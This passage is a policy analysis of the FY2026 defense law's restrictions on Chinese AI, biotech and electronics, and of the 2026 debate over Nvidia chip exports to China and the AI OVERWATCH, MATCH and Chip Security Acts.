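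A model from Alibaba, for example, is banned only if the Secretary issues guidance that covers it, and the ban would then also extend to contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532 as prohibiting systems from these countries generally, which is broader than the enacted text. The law firm Freshfields notes that contractors need to check who developed and owns the AI they use. That is sensible because the Secretary could extend the ban, but the automatic prohibition covers only DeepSeek and High Flyer's other interests.

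The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, military and intelligence operations, or "mission critical functions." The last ground could cover almost any use the department considers important. Section 1532 does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about waivers.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an American company can download a model, retrain it and sell the result under another name. Section 1532 covers "successor" AI but does not settle whether a model that someone else has retrained still counts as "developed by" DeepSeek, so a cautious contractor would assume that it does.

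According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence had until February 16, 2026 to write initial standards requiring the intelligence agencies to remove the DeepSeek application, and any successor, from their national security systems, including systems that contractors run for them. Section 6604 sets no deadline for the removal itself. The standards must allow exceptions for national security purposes and research, with rules to limit the risks.

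Section 6604 refers to an application or service, so an agency that ran a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own computers might not violate it. The National Security Agency would still have to comply with section 1532 because it belongs to the Defense Department, but the Central Intelligence Agency would not. A committee report from U.S. Congress (2025) shows that the House intelligence bill included a section with the same heading as section 6604.

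### Government purchasing: the BIOSECURE Act

Section 851, the BIOSECURE Act, prohibits every federal agency from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern." Agencies also may not contract with anyone who would use them to perform the contract, or who knows that a subcontractor will. Recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend the money on such equipment or services either.

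A company can come under the ban in two ways. The first is to be in the biotechnology business and on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Two Chinese makers of gene-sequencing technology, BGI and MGI Tech, were already on that list, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025). The second is for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to list the company after finding that it:

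- operates under the control or on behalf of a foreign adversary's government;
- makes, distributes, provides or procures biotechnology equipment or services; and
- poses a national security risk because it has ties to an adversary's military or security services, gives that government biological data, or obtains people's biological data without their informed consent.

Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) presents control and risk as alternative conditions, which would make the ban much wider. But Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, which quotes the statute at length, treats all three conditions as necessary. *NDAA Expands US Trade, Technology, and Security Regulations in 2026*, by Duffy, Ostrau and colleagues, does too.

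The ban will take effect in stages. Akin's *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025) and Briefing Papers give these as the latest dates:

1. OMB publishes its first list by December 18, 2026.
2. OMB issues guidance within 180 days of publishing the list, or by June 2027.
3. Regulators revise the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts, within a year of the guidance, or by June 2028.
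4. The ban begins 60 days after that revision for companies on the Pentagon's list and 90 days after it for those that OMB listed, or by August and September 2028.

Duffy and colleagues give 180 days instead of 90 for the companies OMB lists, but both Briefing Papers and Tiber Creek Group have 90.

OMB must notify a company before listing it and allow 90 days for a response. OMB would have had to send the notice by September 19, 2026, to list a company by the December 18 deadline. Companies on the Pentagon's list do not get this chance to respond and must seek removal from that list separately.

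Contracts that predate the ban can continue for five years after the regulation is revised, possibly until mid-2033. According to Latham & Watkins, this grace period does not cover contracts with companies that were on the Pentagon's list when the law took effect. An agency head can also grant a one-year waiver with OMB's approval and extend it once by 180 days. The ban exempts certain intelligence activities, health care overseas, services provided in direct response to a declared public health emergency, and lawfully compiled biological data that is publicly or commercially available.

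The ban's effect on a drug company depends on the contract. Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the federal rulebook can cover agreements to supply drugs to the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not manufacturer discount agreements, because the government buys nothing under them. A drugmaker could therefore use a listed Chinese laboratory for a product it sells privately, but not for work under a covered Veterans Affairs contract. But running two supply chains is expensive. Akin called the ban "seemingly narrow" and expected the listed companies' commercial partners to move away from them quickly.

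Like the GAIN AI Act, BIOSECURE was in the defense bill the Senate passed in October but not in the House bill (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The negotiators kept the core ban and made changes that favored industry. Unlike the version the House passed in 2024, the enacted text names no companies. The *BIOSECURE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Peters and Hagerty introduced on December 11, is a separate bill with the same core ban, and its wording is not a reliable guide to section 851.

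### Government purchasing: electronics, batteries and materials

The other purchasing limits apply only to the Defense Department. Several use the term "foreign entity of concern," which covers companies located in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The table draws on summaries by Crowell & Moring and Briefing Papers.

| Section | What it restricts | When it applies | Main limits |
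|---|---|---|---|
| 834, 835 | Optical glass and computer displays from China | Strategies in effect by January 1, 2030; dependence to end by 2040 | Covers displays only when bought as finished products |
| 842 | Batteries from foreign entities of concern | In phases on January 1 of 2028, 2029 and 2031 | Some exemptions |
| 844, 848 | Critical minerals from non-allied countries, now including gallium and germanium | Section 848 from December 2030 | Waivers available |
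| 847 | Solar modules and inverters from foreign entities of concern | Spending authorized by this law | Exempts projects with third-party financing |
| 849 | Advanced manufacturing machinery | December 18, 2026 | Covers only sellers on the Consolidated Screening List |
| 850 | Computers and printers from listed Chinese companies | Fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2029 | Allows a declining share of purchases until fiscal 2029 |

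Section 850 is the most direct limit on Chinese electronics. It requires that at least 10 percent of the computers and printers the Defense Department acquires in fiscal 2026 come from companies that are not banned, rising to 25 percent in 2027, 50 percent in 2028 and 100 percent in 2029. Banned companies can still supply up to 75 percent in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

The Section 850 ban applies to companies on the Pentagon's list or a similar Treasury list, and to Chinese companies on certain Commerce Department lists. A Chinese computer maker on none of these lists can keep selling to the Pentagon. The ban depends on who made or offered the computer, so an American-brand computer with Chinese components would generally comply.

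The battery rule goes deeper into the supply chain. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that it covers the working parts of battery cells and the technology behind them, including in batteries built into weapons and support equipment. Kraus expects it to affect military robots and drones, many of which depend on Chinese batteries. The rule applies only to contracts signed after enactment, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile.

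Section 833 provides some relief from older sourcing laws. If a contractor finds a banned item while tracing its supply chain and promptly discloses it, the department can temporarily accept the finished product. Officials must determine that the item poses no security or safety risk and send Congress that determination within five days. The contractor must show that it did not knowingly break the rules and must find another supplier. The authority expires on January 1, 2028.

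Congress softened several of these measures before enactment. Earlier versions of the optical glass and display provisions would have imposed restrictions immediately, and the original battery provision had fewer exemptions and allowed less time to comply. Crowell & Moring attributes the slower schedule for glass and displays to the difficulty of replacing Chinese suppliers. The schedule also gives a future Congress plenty of time to weaken the limits.

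Trump's signing statement listed more than 60 provisions that "raise concerns" and suggested that the administration would not carry out parts of the law it considers inconsistent with the president's constitutional powers. Briefing Papers found that only two of the provisions were in the law's main purchasing titles and that none seemed likely to affect purchasing rules directly. The statement is therefore weak evidence of a dispute over the China purchasing limits.

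### Research funding

Section 215 continues the previous year's defense law restriction on Pentagon funding for fundamental research. According to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, the restriction applies if a researcher receives support from an entity on the "1286 list," the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions it considers a risk to research security. A researcher could therefore lose access to Pentagon funding without having broken any export rule.

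Section 845 prohibits grants to companies on the list of Chinese military companies. BIOSECURE will probably affect more laboratories because it applies to grants from every agency. Once it takes effect, a university could not use a federal health research grant to buy a sequencing machine from a listed company, but it could keep using equipment that the company no longer makes.

These provisions attach conditions to federal money. They do not prohibit an American scientist from working with a Chinese colleague on privately funded research, although export controls may apply to the technology they share.

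### The list of Chinese military companies

Many of these restrictions depend on the "1260H list," named after a section of the fiscal 2021 defense law. The Defense Department publishes the list every year to identify Chinese military companies that operate in the United States.

Section 1262 lets the department list more affiliates. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, says these can include firms that a listed company owns or controls, or that act as its agents, even if they operate outside China. This makes it harder for a listed company to sell to the Pentagon through a subsidiary in another country. Section 1263 requires the department to check other government lists every year for companies it should add.

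In July 2025, the House Armed Services Committee agreed to a proposal from Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, to expand the Pentagon's 1260H list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Backs Expanding Pentagon's 1260H List* (2025). The committee also wanted the Pentagon to decide whether two Chinese display makers, BOE Technology and Tianma Microelectronics, belonged on the list.

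The 1260H list matters more now because other sections refer to it. Under the 2026 law, a listed company cannot receive Defense Department grants, and its computers count against the limits in section 850. A listed biotechnology company also falls under BIOSECURE without any finding by OMB.

Crowell & Moring describes section 6703 as prohibiting the intelligence agencies from buying from any company on the list. But the section's heading in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) refers only to Chinese military companies "engaged in biotechnology research, development, or manufacturing," so the ban is probably much narrower. Section 6706, also in the law's intelligence division, concerns identifying entities that support China's military.

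The 1260H list does not by itself prohibit Americans from selling to the companies on it. BIS's license rules for advanced chips apply whether or not the Pentagon has listed the customer.

### Private sales and export controls

The enacted law apparently did not change the rules on private exports of AI chips to China. A survey of its trade and technology provisions by Duffy and colleagues lists no new condition on such sales. Kraus calls the administration's efforts to approve these sales a "notable exception" to the law's general trend toward separating U.S. and Chinese technology. Kharon says the law strengthens export control authorities, but the measures it discusses in detail mainly concern sanctions, investment and company lists.

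Section 1532 bars Pentagon contractors from using DeepSeek models on defense contracts, but BIS still decides whether American chipmakers can sell DeepSeek the hardware to train its next model.

The export control provisions that Congress did enact deal with other goods and countries. Section 1085 exempts transfers under AUKUS, the defense partnership among Australia, Britain and the United States, from certain notification and consent requirements. It also calls for a report on faster licensing for the partners and an update to the list of technologies excluded from that treatment. The law also gave the Defense Department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop a framework for reforming its policies on technology transfer and disclosure to foreign governments. The framework must provide for annual audits of denied license applications, so it could influence export decisions, but it covers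 defense technology rather than commercial chip sales.

Section 5603 directed the State Department to study whether to charge a fee for each application to export weapons and other defense articles, and to report to Congress within 90 days, by March 18, 2026. The study does not cover AI chips, which fall under the Commerce Department's separate system.

One other provision, Section 8102, affects private deals, but it covers land rather than technology. It lets CFIUS expand the list of sensitive sites near which it can review foreign real estate purchases. The list can include intelligence facilities and national laboratories as well as military bases. A Chinese company buying land near a national laboratory could face a review, but the provision does not affect what American companies sell to China.

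## Chip sales and chip bills after the removal, December 2025 to December 2026

The fiscal 2026 law left the administration to decide which AI chips Nvidia could sell to China. On December 8, 2025, as negotiators released the bill's text without the GAIN AI Act, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there and that the U.S. government would receive 25 percent of the sales. Members of Congress who wanted tighter controls spent the next year working on successor bills. By early December 2026, three were close to being added to the fiscal 2027 defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

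### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

Trump's offer of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, covered only approved customers. It excluded Blackwell chips and Rubin, the generation after them.

BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the proposed B30A does not because its TPP is about 30,000.

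A license also depends on several conditions:

- The seller must certify that American customers have enough of the chip, and that making it for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans.
- The total processing power of a model shipped to China cannot exceed half of what U.S. customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
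- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and military use is off limits.

If American customers had received 200,000 H200s, for example, Nvidia could ship up to 100,000 to China.

The first condition partly supports the claim by Banks's office that the rule adopted the GAIN AI Act's core principles. But the rule gives American buyers no notice of a sale and no right to buy the chips instead, and BIS can change the rule at any time.

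Unlike the 15 percent the government had sought on H20 sales, the 25 percent payment is an import tariff, which Trump imposed on the Taiwanese-made chips when they enter the United States for testing. The tariff avoids the most obvious objection under the constitutional ban on export taxes, but a court could still ask whether a tariff aimed largely at goods bound for export is really an export tax.

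Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who had supported the GAIN AI Act, thought the rule's safeguards would fail. According to a summary of his argument in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the safeguards would neither stop China's AI industry from closing the gap nor keep the chips from its military. McGuire wanted a ban on all AI chip exports to China.

### How many H200s reached China

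The Export Control Reform Act keeps most license information confidential, so the number of approved chips is hard to establish. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers but that it had earned no revenue from them. Feith testified that none had arrived as of April.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its less advanced chips in China in the three months ending in October 2026, according to *Congress Moves Toward Tightening Restrictions on AI Chip Sales to China*, a December report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. On its November earnings call, the company said it had stopped selling H200s under license and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

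The $2.4 billion allows a rough upper limit on H200 shipments in that quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip:

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

The true number was lower if the total included other models. Measured by TPP, 80,000 H200s equal about 21,000 B300s. That is 0.3 percent of the American output that the Institute for Progress expected for 2026, but 13 to 34 percent of its estimate for Huawei. Even modest sales in one quarter could therefore have added noticeably to China's supply of computing power.

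### The SAFE Act's 30-month freeze

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had tried to prevent such a decision four days before Trump announced it. Their Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act would have required the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to deny licenses for any chip more advanced than those it already allowed to go to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. After that, the department would have had to brief Congress a month before loosening the rules.

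The freeze would have blocked the H200, because the most capable Nvidia chip then approved for China was the H20. It was also simpler than the GAIN AI Act, since it did not depend on American demand or a seller's backlog. But it would have tied policy to whatever the rules happened to allow on one date, however quickly chips improved.

Congress did not enact the SAFE Act. Its central idea, a time-limited ban, became part of the AI OVERWATCH Act, with a threshold that did not cover the H200. Ricketts cosponsored the Senate version of that bill.

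### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act covers

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists FDD Action, American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's backers. Banks introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Warren.

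The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has two categories of chip. "Covered" chips are almost the same ones as in the later versions of the GAIN AI Act, including any that meet the bandwidth test. Exporters would need a license for each sale of these chips to a country of concern. "Restricted" chips are a more powerful subset, and the bill would ban their sale to those countries for a time. A covered chip is restricted if it has:

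- a TPP of at least 21,000;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21; or
- a first marketing date after January 1, 2026, and performance at or above the much lower limits in existing rules, such as a TPP of 4,800.

Both categories exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

The first two limits sit just above the H200. Its processor has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is:

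15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The third limit addresses Nvidia's practice of designing new chips to fall just below each threshold. Under S. 4456, a new chip with exactly the H200's performance would be restricted even though the H200 itself would not. Nvidia could keep applying to sell old designs but could not build a better chip for China that falls just under the 21,000 limit.

| Chip | TPP | Covered: license and notice to Congress | Restricted: temporary ban |
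|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | below 3,000 | Yes, because of its bandwidth | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | Yes | No |
| New 2026 chip as powerful as the H200 | 15,832 | Yes | Yes |
| B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | Yes | Yes |

The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add others from the export regulations' arms embargo list. Mast's original bill also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, but the April and June 2026 texts did not. As in the revised GAIN AI Act, the rules would also cover foreign subsidiaries of these countries' companies.

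### How a sale would proceed

In June 2026, Mast offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill. The text is in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Suppose Nvidia already holds a license to ship 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Beijing when that text becomes law:

1. The license ends on the day of enactment.
2. BIS must deny any new application within one business day until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy."
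3. Nvidia can then apply again. If BIS wants to approve the sale, it must first send the application and several certifications to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees.
4. BIS must wait at least 30 days before issuing the license. The period is 60 days for papers sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress usually takes its summer break.
5. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days of receiving the papers, BIS cannot issue the license.

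An application to sell B200s would never get as far as the third step while the ban on restricted chips lasted.

Steps 1 and 2 would stop all sales of covered chips, including H20s, for a period that the administration largely controls. Mast's text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could deliver a short document within weeks if it wanted exports to resume, or delay it if it wanted to end them. It is unclear whether the two steps survived later negotiations. Banks's July 2026 summary of the Senate version mentions the strategy but not the end of existing licenses or the pause.

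The strategy would have to address whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, a question from the 2025 debate. Commerce would also have to compare Chinese and American chip production and, where feasible, estimate what China's AI industry could do with only its own chips and equipment.

### What the government would have to certify

The certifications in step 3 could matter more than the vote in Congress. BIS would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and state that the government has no information to the contrary. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services, so BIS would have to explain how the license's conditions address that obligation.

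A second certification, like the GAIN AI Act, is meant to protect American buyers. BIS would have to find that the sale would not harm the availability of covered chips, or of major components such as high-bandwidth memory, for Americans. FDD Action defended this requirement by arguing that American companies should not wait in line behind customers in countries of concern. Including memory improves on the 2025 text because chips with different processors can depend on the same memory supply.

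BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not hurt the U.S. lead over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. Exporting one unit raises China's total to 11, and the American lead falls from 10 times to:

100 ÷ 11 ≈ 9.1 times

The bill does not define an adverse impact, so this certification could work as a ban or a formality, depending on who is in office. On a strict reading, almost any sale to China would fail it. An administration that favored sales would probably argue that only a significant change counts.

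### Congress's 30-day window

The review period follows a procedure that Congress has used for foreign arms sales since 1976, as FDD Action points out. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, which suggests that it would seldom block a chip sale. In 2019, Trump vetoed three such resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him.

The AI OVERWATCH Act's 30-day deadline makes a joint resolution even harder to enact. A joint resolution needs approval from both chambers and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to decide. Congress would therefore have to pass the resolution in under three weeks and, if the president vetoed it, override the veto in the time left.

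The provision on issuing licenses in S. 4456 gave Congress even less power. It required the 30-day wait but did not mention a resolution. However, accounts of the version under negotiation in December 2026 describe a period for blocking sales.

Notifying the committees could still influence policy without a vote. They would learn the buyer, quantity and conditions of every proposed sale, which BIS otherwise keeps confidential. They could then hold hearings, delay nominations or publicly press the seller before any chips shipped. A chipmaker might turn down a controversial customer to avoid that pressure.

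### Remote access

Mast's June text did little about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, requiring only that "trusted" American companies guard against improper remote access in return for an exemption from some license rules. The Senate's July version went further. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Commerce would have to certify that a sale of less advanced chips would not help unauthorized parties use them remotely.

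By December, the bill also contained provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in data centers abroad, a cause Senator Dave McCormick had championed. Al-Eqtisadiah did not describe how the provisions would work. The separate Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three bills headed for the defense package.

The administration had begun to act on its own. In November 2026, at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, Commerce approved a rule as a first step toward blocking Chinese access to clusters large enough to train advanced models. Chinese companies apparently expected more restrictions. They were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity outside China before Washington tightened the rules, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

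### How the design differs from the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made exports depend on whether American customers were waiting for chips. Nvidia could in principle have sold even Blackwell chips to China once Americans had declined them, subject to BIS approval. The first test under the AI OVERWATCH Act is how powerful a chip is, which addresses the complaint by Howell and *Reason* that the earlier bill did not account for what chips could do in a Chinese data center. For less powerful chips, American supply is only one of several factors the government must consider in licensing.

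| | GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason to block a sale | American orders are waiting | The chip is too powerful, or BIS cannot make the certifications |
| Who certifies | The seller | BIS |
| Blackwell-class chips | Eligible once Americans have declined them | Banned for a set time |
| American buyers' right to take over a sale | Yes | No |
| Congress's role in each sale | None | At least 30 days' notice |
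| Countries of concern | About two dozen | Five, plus any the Secretary of State adds |

The change addressed several objections the industry had raised in 2025. Sellers would not have to publish notices of their sales, and a single late order for an American startup would no longer be enough to block a shipment. In exchange, chipmakers would be unable to sell their best products to China while the ban lasted.

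The bill would also leave startups with no right to buy the chips in a proposed sale and no formal part in deciding whether American supply was adequate. It is closer to a conventional export control, and its benefits for American buyers depend mostly on how carefully BIS studies the market.

### The MATCH Act and chipmaking equipment

The MATCH Act would limit China's access to the machines it uses to make its own chips. Advanced chip factories need lithography scanners, which project tiny patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of these scanners, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other essential equipment. A purely American restriction would still let Chinese factories buy from both companies.

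The bill would press allied governments to adopt controls like those of the United States. Under the version negotiators were considering in December 2026, American officials would first have to negotiate with the main allies, which would have 150 days to align their rules (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If the allies did not, the administration would have to apply American controls to equipment made abroad.

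Servicing may be as important as new sales. Lithography scanners need regular maintenance and spare parts, so cutting off service could reduce output at factories that already have the machines. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted equipment in China, but negotiators changed it to require U.S. permission instead. Al-Eqtisadiah considered the changes a limited victory for the toolmakers. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

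The MATCH Act fills a gap left by the GAIN AI Act by covering chipmaking equipment. If chip controls give Huawei a protected market, as Nvidia had warned, restricting equipment makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet demand there. Controlling both chips and equipment makes more sense than controlling either alone if the aim is to limit China's total computing power.

It also carries more diplomatic risk. The Netherlands and Japan would have to give up sales by their companies under the threat of American rules, and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers if the controls had gaps. The negotiating period gives allies a chance to shape the restrictions, but also gives Chinese factories time to stock up.

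### The Senate package of July 2026

Banks announced on July 14, 2026, that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill. The Senate had not yet adopted the act, which was in the manager's amendment along with the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect chips diverted to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three acts with bipartisan support, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that Banks's office reposted.

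The same report said that the Senate package shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. The ban in Mast's June amendment had no end date. If the 18-month version became law in December 2026, the ban would run until about June 2028. By coincidence, the SAFE Act's 30-month freeze would also have ended then if Congress had passed the act in December 2025.

Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, so its best chip in December 2026 will probably be one or two generations old when the eighteen-month ban ends. That may make later approval easier to defend politically, but an older chip can still be far better than what China can make in quantity, as the H200 was.

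Banks presented the ban as writing Trump's own policy into law, since the president had refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. This made the bill easier for Republicans to support than the GAIN AI Act, which had openly conflicted with the administration's plans for H20 sales. The ban would also stop Trump from changing his policy for 18 months.

On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill for reasons unrelated to the package. They objected to the bill's cost and opposed the war with Iran. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that bill with the Senate text, which was still the Armed Services Committee's version.

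A defense bill can still become law after a delay on the Senate floor. In several recent years, leaders have negotiated one without the Senate ever passing its own version. But the delay made the July package weaker evidence of support than the package the Senate adopted in October 2025.

### Objections from industry and Beijing

Technology companies opposed all three bills, but their priorities differed. Nvidia stood to lose the most from the AI OVERWATCH Act, and the equipment makers from the MATCH Act. The trade association ITI also lobbied against export control bills.

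Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected to the Chip Security Act, arguing that chip-tracking technology was untested and might not be feasible. This objection has some force against a requirement for precise location checks, but much less against the later versions of the bill, which would let companies rely on inventories and audits. Nvidia also weakened the objection in November by requiring some of its customers to use tracking software.

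Beijing objected to the whole package. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu said markets and companies' choices had created those chains, and accused the United States of politicizing trade and technology.

The warning about supply chains is most relevant to the MATCH Act, which would affect Dutch and Japanese companies as well as American ones. The appeal to market choices is less persuasive because the Chinese government had discouraged its companies from buying the H20. But China could retaliate. It is a major supplier of materials that chipmakers need, including gallium and germanium, so American companies could bear costs that do not appear in Nvidia's or ASML's sales figures.

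### The smuggling cases and Megaspeed

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders, with smuggling AI servers worth billions of dollars into China. The charges cast doubt on what Huang had told reporters in 2025, while Nvidia was seeking export licenses: "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He had also joked that no one could put a two-ton Grace Blackwell system in a backpack.

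A few days after the charges, Warren and Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether these remarks had misled officials and influenced their decision to grant the licenses, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The size of Nvidia's systems was always a weak argument against the risk of smuggling, because the alleged scheme involved whole servers, which ordinary freight companies can carry.

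A second inquiry concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia partner that the U.S. government suspected of helping China obtain export-controlled chips. It became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026, after reports of Huang's personal ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. Beijing denied that the executive was a spy. Huang resigned as chief executive and returned 11 days later with Trump's help.

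Neither inquiry had established that Nvidia broke the law. The important question for export policy was whether the company and the Commerce Department had checked closely enough where chips were going. Lawmakers criticized Lutnick for how the department supervised Nvidia's exports and for its refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

The affair quickly increased support for new controls. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and that there was a "developing consensus" in Congress for doing so. A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans were keen to use the defense bill to do so. A year earlier, House leaders had been among the likely obstacles to the GAIN AI Act.

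### Huang's testimony

On December 3, 2026, Huang gave the public testimony that Warren had called for a year earlier, as the only witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. Members of two House committees had interviewed him two days earlier.

At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia's chips sometimes end up in Chinese hands but said he had "great confidence" that the company's own customers did not send them there, according to CBS News. He said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. In his prepared testimony (*Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*), he also denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to companies that diverted its products.

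These statements are compatible if the chips are diverted further down the chain, when a customer sells a server to a buyer who resells it. But a chipmaker that cannot track its chips past the first customer has little basis for great confidence about later sales. The Chip Security Act is supposed to correct that lack of information.

Huang's answers to Warren also raised doubts about the government's investigation. Asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, Huang replied, "Not that I recall," and he knew of no law enforcement request for Nvidia to preserve or hand over records. Warren contrasted this with Trump's assurance that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. The absence of evidence would mean little if investigators had not questioned Huang or sought Nvidia's records, but they could have been gathering information from customers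 and shippers without approaching him.

Before the hearing ended, the committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick by voice vote in case he did not appear on December 17. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, made the motion, saying that Lutnick had indicated he was reluctant to attend. Lutnick wrote on X that day that he would be there.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement and its new position

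On November 30, three days before Huang's testimony to Congress, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export control and national security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for U.S. government audits, according to Faisal.

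Nvidia did not strictly contradict itself, because tracking software is different from the kill switch it argued against in 2025. But it had conceded that it could monitor some customers' chips after a sale, which weakens the argument that such monitoring is impractical.

The software would probably help most when an established data center quietly removes chips from its racks. It would help less with servers that a front company buys and ships to China without installing them, and it does not cover customers other than neoclouds. Nvidia could also relax a company policy later, while a law would apply to its competitors and let the government set the standard of proof.

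Huang's position on the GAIN AI Act also seemed to have changed. At the hearing, he said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks asked how that fit with Nvidia's campaign against the bill and with Huang's 2025 remark that the bill would harm the United States. Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill.

The change was smaller than it looked, because Huang had said much the same in December 2025 while Nvidia was opposing the bill. Nvidia conceded more by halting H200 sales, since it gave up revenue that its licenses allowed. But the halt was voluntary, so Nvidia could resume sales once the pressure eased.

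### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to put the three bills in the final defense package, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Al-Eqtisadiah cited people familiar with the talks as saying that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that the bills had undergone only minor changes.

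Scott's support removed the risk of an objection from the Senate committee responsible for export controls. The news comes from unnamed sources. A report exactly a year earlier that negotiators were leaving out the GAIN AI Act also relied on unnamed sources, and it proved correct.

The White House had taken no public position on the bills in July and had apparently not endorsed them by early December. Trump had repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips from China, as the temporary ban would do. But the AI OVERWATCH Act would also limit the administration's freedom to license the H200, and the MATCH Act could force it into a dispute with allies. Officials often seek last-minute changes at this stage of a defense bill, so they could still ask for weaker terms on either point.

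Outside observers were fairly optimistic. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted money for the military and the war in Iran, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His claim is too strong, since Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense bill and Congress had to override him. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass and expected concessions on both sides.

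People familiar with the talks expected leaders to release the negotiated text within days. As of December 4, it was not public, and neither chamber had voted on it.
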